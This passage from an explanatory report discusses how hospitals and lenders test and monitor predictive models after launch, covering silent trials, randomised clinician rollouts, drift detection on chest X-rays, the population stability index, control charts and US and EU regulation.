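A silent trial can miss rare problems. If a fault affects one child in 500, a trial of 150 children has a 74% chance of including no affected children. The hospital can partly make up for this by adding stored cases of rare conditions, or images chosen to be difficult. The orthopaedic guide suggests scans with severe distortion from metal implants.

A silent trial's result also applies only to the conditions during the trial. If the Toronto trial had finished before the file format changed, it would not have detected the problem. It also could not have detected problems caused by a new scanner or treatment policy introduced after the trial.

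A silent trial also leaves doctors' behaviour unchanged. The pneumonia model's low risk scores for asthma patients and the predictions of a sepsis model that relied on blood culture orders would therefore still look accurate until staff began acting on them.

A timing test like the one used on Epic's model can detect when a model relies on orders. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes also having independent reviewers estimate the earliest and latest times the condition could have begun. An alert after the latest of these times but before clinicians recognized the condition is good evidence of a useful early warning. An alert long before the condition began may be a false alarm in a patient who later fell ill. A silent trial suits this comparison because the alerts cannot have prompted the clinicians.

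A silent trial also cannot show what staff will do with the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial cannot directly show whether software saves pathologists time. It also cannot show how often doctors would follow a wrong prediction, because finding that out requires letting some of them see the predictions.

### Showing the output to some clinicians

The next stage is limited use with a comparison group. A hospital might give the model to a random half of its clinicians, much as Cooper and colleagues proposed for pneumonia. This is more reliable than the method in one study of sepsis alerts, which compared the periods before and after launch.

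Choosing clinicians at random is often better than choosing patients, because a doctor who sees the model's advice for one patient may apply what it taught them to the next. The cost is a larger trial. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. If m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then

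effective number of patients = actual number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 clinicians, 100 patients each and a correlation of 0.02, 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 independent ones. Recruiting more clinicians would help more than adding patients for the same 20.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a staged introduction at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. The tool, AI Consult, acted as a safety net, and clinicians made all the final decisions. An audit found no case in which its recommendations had directly harmed a patient, and Penda then randomised clinicians for a wider rollout. During an initial familiarisation period, observers noticed that slow computer systems were delaying the tool's feedback, a problem that testing before launch had not revealed. The main evaluation ran from 1 March to 18 April 2025. Managers actively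 encouraged use during that time, so a clinic that only installed the software might get a different result.

The Toronto model is moving to this stage in a trial with a different design. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the hospital planned to enrol 322 children between August 2026 and January 2027. For each child, a clinician writes a plan, sees the model's prediction and may then change the plan. An expert makes the final decision without knowing whether the clinician changed the plan.

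This design protects patients and lets researchers compare each clinician's decisions with and without the model. But the main measure is the share of plans that clinicians change, which would count a harmful change the same as a helpful one. A secondary measure, agreement with the expert, should help distinguish them. However, the expert discusses the revised plan with the clinician before deciding, so a wrong prediction could influence the expert too. The trial also has no separate group of children treated without the model, so it cannot show whether using the model improves children's health.

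### How soon hospitals come to rely on models

American hospitals are adopting AI faster than they expected. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey responses from 2,203 hospitals. In 2024, 32% used generative AI, which produces text and other content, and another 25% planned to start within a year. By 2025, 77% were using it. The study also found that 69% of hospitals used predictive models, and about three-quarters of those hospitals had models from the company that supplied their medical record software. Doctors have adopted AI quickly too. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used it.

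Local testing is common but far from universal. Healthcare Dive reports on a study from January 2025 in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to do both. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives more recent figures for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models:

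| Evaluation of all or most models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% |

In 2024, 58.1% also monitored models after launch. Hospitals reported these percentages themselves, and the figures don't measure how good the tests were. A hospital could count a quick check on old records as an evaluation, and such a check might have missed the fault in Toronto. Many health systems also lack the facilities for better tests. In *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, Pennic (2026) reports that 93% of the health systems surveyed used AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

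A hospital may adopt a model that staff then ignore, so adoption does not establish reliance. There is less evidence on how quickly clinicians come to depend on a model. The experiments Sánchez reviewed suggest that readers can start following incorrect advice within a single session, but results from the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether doctors lose skill.

During limited use, a hospital can prepare for both problems. It can count how often clinicians change a correct plan to a wrong one after seeing the model's output, and have them handle some cases without the model throughout this period. It should also wait until the comparison is complete before cutting staff or reassigning their hours, so that it can still withdraw the model easily.

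### What the law requires and what is voluntary

In the United States, a company that makes software counted as a medical device generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, although some low-risk products are exempt. A 2016 law excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so a company could not use the exclusion to sell the Toronto model to American hospitals.

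A model that uses only medical records may qualify, but the law also requires clinicians to be able to review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software. *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that a qualifying model is exempt from the FDA's device rules before and after launch. The hospital's own testing may then be the only independent check. In January 2026 the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

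FDA authorisation does not mean that a device has improved patients' health. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, and 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial. The researchers may have missed evidence for some devices, but a hospital should not assume that it exists.

In the European Union, a company must put a CE mark on medical software before selling it. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, an independent body must first assess the maker's evidence. Under certain conditions, hospitals can make software for their own patients without a CE mark. The EU's AI Act adds requirements, including human oversight, for many AI medical devices, but as of December 2026 these do not yet apply.

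Products on the market can still have little published evidence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 products in Europe, Australia and America that analyse eye images. Seven had no published, peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy. The other 29 were covered by 131 studies, only 38% of which were independent of the manufacturer.

Neither the FDA's device rules nor the EU's require each hospital that buys a model to run a silent trial. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. The guidance encourages local testing and monitoring but is voluntary. The Adelaide researchers want silent trials to become mandatory.

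Once a medical device is on the market, its maker must report serious incidents to regulators in the United States and the EU. American hospitals must also report deaths that a device may have caused. For software outside the device rules, reporting is largely voluntary. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). All these systems depend on someone noticing the error and connecting it to the software. If a model wrongly cleared a child's kidney, doctors might not find out until a later scan showed damage.

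## What monitoring after launch can and cannot detect

Scanners, patients and lending practices can change after launch, so institutions have to keep checking a model for as long as they rely on it. The facts about a new patient or borrower are available at once, but the outcome may not be known for months or years. Many monitoring systems therefore look for changes in a model's inputs, though these changes may or may not affect its accuracy.

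### Chest X-rays through the arrival of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared accuracy tracking with input monitoring at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system near Toronto. The data were 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. A neural network estimated the probability of each of 14 findings in every image, and software extracted the correct answers from the radiologists' reports.

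To track accuracy, the researchers averaged the network's AUROC over the 14 findings. They also built three detectors that needed no correct answers. An image detector compressed each X-ray into 512 numbers, an output detector used the network's 14 probabilities, and a combined detector used both. Each one compared a set of older cases with a set of newer ones:

gap = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

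If nothing has changed, the gap should be close to zero. The researchers shuffled images between the two sets many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. They counted a change as detected when fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a gap as large as the real one.

The pandemic test compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The combined detector registered the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the AUROC hardly changed.

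The study shows that a hospital's patients can change greatly while average accuracy stays the same. It does not show that accuracy tracking missed a failure, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, and the network could score well on an infected patient by reporting cloudy lungs, as the radiologist did. Radiologists could see the change themselves, but a hospital would still want to know of it, since a model with no category for a new disease may need one.

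Averages also hid changes in the scores for individual findings when Kore and colleagues simulated a shift of patients between hospital sites. The average measures changed by less than 3%, while some of the individual scores changed more. Tracking every finding separately would be more sensitive, but the researchers found those scores very noisy.

### How many X-rays a detector needs

The simulated changes show how much detection depends on sample size. The researchers replaced part of the newer set with X-rays of men only. With 4,000 images in each set, the combined detector detected the change once the replacements reached 40%. With 500 images, it never detected the change. Trillium produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, so a hospital a tenth of its size would need about ten months to collect that many.

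If half the patients are men initially, replacing 40% of all patients with men raises the share of men to 70%. A clerk could easily detect that change by counting the men recorded in 500 files from each period. Hospitals should therefore monitor recorded facts such as age, sex, site and scanner directly, and use image detectors for changes that nobody records.

Sensitivity also varied between groups for reasons the researchers could not explain. The combined detector detected a 5% replacement with patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% replacement for patients over 65. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so a 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, but rarity did not explain the results for inpatients and outpatients. A hospital that serves mostly older people could have a detector that works poorly for them.

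### What to do about an alarm

When a detector registers a change, the hospital still has to find out what changed and whether it matters. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (2026) examines which response is justified when monitors disagree about chest X-rays. It also cites guidance that hospitals should decide in advance how staff will respond to an alarm. Without such a plan, staff may ignore alarms or withdraw a model that still works.

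Kore and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy again when an alarm goes off. This would suit a hospital that has to pay radiologists to label images, because it could reserve most of that spending for times when something has changed.

Input monitoring can also show that an accuracy check has gone out of date. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, and each month staff check its results for 90 men and 10 women, matching the hospital's mix of patients. The error rate is 11%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true error rate rises to 19%, but the same check will still give 11%.

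### The population stability index

Lenders have monitored inputs for much longer than hospitals. Their usual measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of borrowers in each score band now with the share when developers built the model:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The sum runs over all the bands, and every term is zero or positive because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. GARP's *Probability of default pros and cons of the population stability index*, from an association of risk managers, gives the usual rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 is excellent and one above 0.25 is poor.

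Suppose a lender has two score bands with equal numbers of borrowers, and default rates of 2% and 10%. The table shows two changes:

| Situation | Share in safer band | Defaults in safer band | Defaults in riskier band | All defaults | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When built | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6% | 0 |
| More safe borrowers | 70% | 2% | 10% | 4.4% | 0.17 |
| Safer band becomes riskier | 50% | 4% | 10% | 7% | 0 |

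In the second row, the index leaves the excellent range even though every predicted risk is still correct and the lender has fewer defaults. In the third row, the index is zero even though defaults in the safer band have doubled. The formula doesn't include outcomes, so the index can detect a change in the mix of borrowers but not a change in the relationship between scores and defaults. It would also have been zero in the invented mortgage example, where loan officers stopped interviewing applicants but the applicants' scores stayed the same.

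A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes can raise the index if it also alters an input. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every borrower gains an enquiry, and many look riskier although their risk hasn't changed. The index would rise, but only an investigation could distinguish this from an influx of riskier borrowers.

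The fixed thresholds also ignore sample size. If nothing has changed and the original shares are known exactly, chance alone produces an average index of roughly

(number of bands − 1) / number of new borrowers

With ten equal bands and 100 borrowers, the average is 0.09, and the index would pass 0.1 in more than a third of checks. With 10,000 borrowers the average is 0.0009, so a value of 0.05 would be strong evidence of a real change even though it counts as excellent under the rule. *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026) shows that the index belongs to a family of standard statistical measures, which gives lenders a sounder way to test for drift. In large samples, however, a test will flag differences too small to matter, so du Pisanie and colleagues also propose measuring how far the two distributions overlap. The overlap in the second row of the table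 is 80%, a figure that a manager can understand without a rule of thumb.

Lenders also need to check each input separately. If a change in one input makes borrowers look safer and a change in another makes them look riskier, the average predicted risk may stay the same.

### Waiting for outcomes

To detect a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome, an institution has to compare predictions with outcomes. Lenders often define default as three missed payments within 12 months. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) point out in *PDx* that a model using this definition is trained on loans that are already a year old when the lender starts using the model. The lender then has to wait another year to check the model's first predictions.

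A small portfolio may not reveal that a model underestimates risk. If a model predicts that 5 of 100 borrowers will default, ten or more defaults would be surprising, since chance would produce that many only about 3% of the time. But if the true risk had doubled to 10%, there would still be a 45% chance of nine or fewer defaults.

Amed's team retrained several models every month and kept whichever did best on later loans. Models that combine decision trees usually did best, but needed frequent updates to stay ahead. Frequent retraining helps a lender follow gradual change, but it cannot remove the year's delay. It can also fit the model to temporary conditions, such as the low default rates during pandemic aid.

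Early indicators shorten the wait. A lender can count missed payments in a loan's first months and project the rest from older loans:

forecast defaults = early missed payments × (eventual defaults / early missed payments on older loans)

If 3% of earlier borrowers missed an early payment and 9% eventually defaulted, a new group with 4% missing payments should have a default rate of about 12%. But the ratio of defaults to early missed payments can change. If payment holidays cut recorded missed payments from 4% to 2%, the forecast falls to 6% even though the borrowers are just as likely to default.

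Once outcomes arrive, lenders and hospitals should track calibration separately within each band of predicted risk. In the third row of the lending table, actual defaults are 17% above the prediction overall, which might be mistaken for the effect of a bad year, but in the safer band they are double the prediction for that band.

### Control charts and false alarms

Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, running it monthly gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), assuming the tests are independent. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing, so a hospital that ran their detectors every month at the same threshold could expect false alarms.

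Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, can limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole period. A simple version adds up the errors in a model's predictions:

running total = Σ (actual outcome − predicted risk)

A monitor can keep a running total of the outcome minus the predicted risk for each case, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. While the model is well calibrated, the total fluctuates around zero. If the true risk rises above the predicted risk, the total climbs.

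Suppose a hospital plans to follow 1,000 patients, each with a predicted risk of 10%, and wants to detect only increases in risk. If it sets the alarm to go off when events exceed the predicted number by 19, the chance of a false alarm at any point across all 1,000 patients is about 5%. If the true risk is 15% from the start, the excess grows by an average of 0.05 events per patient and reaches the limit after about 380 patients. Raising the limit to 24 cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 1% but delays detection to about 480 patients. Managers can choose between these limits before launch, based on whether a missed failure or a needless investigation would be worse.

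In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a more flexible chart. Its limits adjust as the mix of patients changes, and it allows for uncertainty about the model's accuracy at launch. They tested it on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. When they left the model unchanged, the chart gave an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. A version they kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

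That alarm concerned calibration, which the AUROC in the Trillium study could not measure. Kore and colleagues also tried a measure that partly reflects calibration, but it was not much better than the others at detecting change. They suggest that their network may have been poorly calibrated from the start.

### Monitoring the suspected shortcut

An institution that knows which shortcut a model might use can monitor that shortcut directly. In the invented scanner example, the share of patients with portable scans rose from 18% to 50% whether the hospital bought more machines or took over a ward of bedridden patients.

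The stability index for scanner type is 0.49 after both the purchase and the takeover, far above the alarm threshold, but only the purchase made the model's risk estimates wrong. Confirming the diagnoses of 50 patients who had portable scans would distinguish the two cases, since about 5 would be ill after the purchase and 25 after the takeover.

The practice that links a shortcut to the outcome is often easier to monitor than the outcome. A hospital can require staff to report new scanners, file formats and treatment policies to whoever maintains its models. If it uses a sepsis model, it can also track the share of correct alerts that come before a doctor orders any test. A lender can track how often loan officers interview applicants or check their income, without waiting for a default. These checks work only for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

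### When a model changes the outcomes

Monitoring becomes harder when people act on a model's predictions. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, each with a 40% risk of septic shock under usual care. Doctors treat them early and prevent 30 of the 40 expected cases. The records then show 10 cases of shock and 90 apparent false alarms. The hospital might switch off the model, even though its alerts helped doctors prevent those 30 cases. If the hospital instead retrained the model on those records, the model would learn to predict low risk for such patients, as the pneumonia models did for patients with asthma.

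The problem is worst for events that treatment can prevent. A model that detects existing fluid around the lungs is easier to monitor, because later treatment does not change what the X-ray showed. In lending, a prediction can even help cause the outcome it predicts. A borrower with a high predicted risk pays a higher interest rate, and the larger payments may cause a default.

Hospitals that monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment did not affect, can misjudge the risk because these patients are not typical. Suppose doctors treat the 80 sickest-looking of 100 flagged patients, and 5 of the other 20 go into shock. The rate among the untreated is 25%, although the risk for all 100 without early treatment was 40%.

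Feng and colleagues show that a control chart can still work on untreated patients under either of two conditions. One is that doctors' decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts. The other allows doctors to use unrecorded facts, but requires the resulting bias to stay constant at each level of predicted risk:

bias = risk for all patients without treatment − risk among untreated patients

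If the bias in the example stays at 15 percentage points, a rise in risk from 25% to 35% among untreated patients correctly indicates a 10-point rise for all patients. The chart has to track the risk at a given prediction, because an AUROC calculated on untreated patients would change whenever doctors treated a different mix of patients.

The bias could change as doctors gain confidence in a model. A study of TREWS, another sepsis alert system, found that clinicians' responses depended on their earlier experience with it. Greater trust also leaves fewer untreated patients, so a serious failure takes longer to detect. If doctors treat 95% of flagged patients, 1,000 alerts provide only 50 usable outcomes.

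Another remedy gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. If doctors leave 20% of one kind of patient untreated, each untreated patient of that kind counts five times. If they leave 1% untreated, each counts 100 times, and one unusual patient can distort the result. The hospital also has to estimate these percentages while doctors' habits are changing.

Withholding some alerts at random would avoid most of these assumptions, but it could harm patients. In the sepsis example, withholding 5% of 1,000 alerts would leave 50 patients without early treatment and lead to about 15 additional cases of shock. The hospital would learn the true risk only to within about 14 percentage points. Withholding alerts is hard to justify when they clearly help, but more defensible near the alert threshold, where the benefit is uncertain. Randomization is also more defensible in lending,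 where approving a random sample of applicants risks losing money rather than harming patients.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) recommends deciding what a monitoring system should detect before choosing between ordinary records and experiments of this kind. It also describes a view of monitoring in which the goal is both to measure a model's performance and to limit how many people a faulty model affects. On that view, a hospital might accept a less precise estimate if it arrived sooner.

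### What American supervisors ask of banks

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addresses these problems for American banks. It calls for banks to examine a model's design and data (conceptual soundness), keep checking that it works as intended (ongoing monitoring), and compare its predictions with what actually happened (outcomes analysis). It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed.

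The full text, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted in 2017 and also publishes (FDIC, 2024), addresses several of the failures in mortgage lending. It warns that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good economic times, and that if a credit model does not account for changes in how a bank approves loans, the bank may make costly decisions before the model's performance visibly worsens. It adds that held-out tests are no substitute for comparing forecasts with outcomes from a later period.

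For models with long forecasts, the guidance recommends early-warning measures alongside that comparison. When a bank adjusts a model, it should test the old and new versions on the same outcomes. This test would have revealed the error in the mortgage default models that yearly refitting partly hid. Banks should also record when staff override a model and whether the overrides improve results. Frequent or successful overrides suggest that staff have relevant information that the model lacks.

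The guidance notes that people who profit from a model have little reason to question it. Users may believe a model is safe because its decisions have turned out well for the bank. The guidance proposes independent challenge as the remedy, but this depends on the bank giving critics real influence.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three checks and effective challenge but is less prescriptive:

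| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Models covered | Quantitative models in general | Complex quantitative models, including AI that is neither generative nor agentic |

The new guidance therefore covers an AI model that estimates the risk of default, but not a language model that writes credit reports or an agent that handles applications. Under it, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies said they would soon ask for public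 comment on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US administration's new name for AI, announced a framework to help examiners assess banks' AI systems. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance still covers other AI models. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that monitoring under the framework may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The framework creates no enforceable requirements either, so banks still largely decide how closely to monitor their models.
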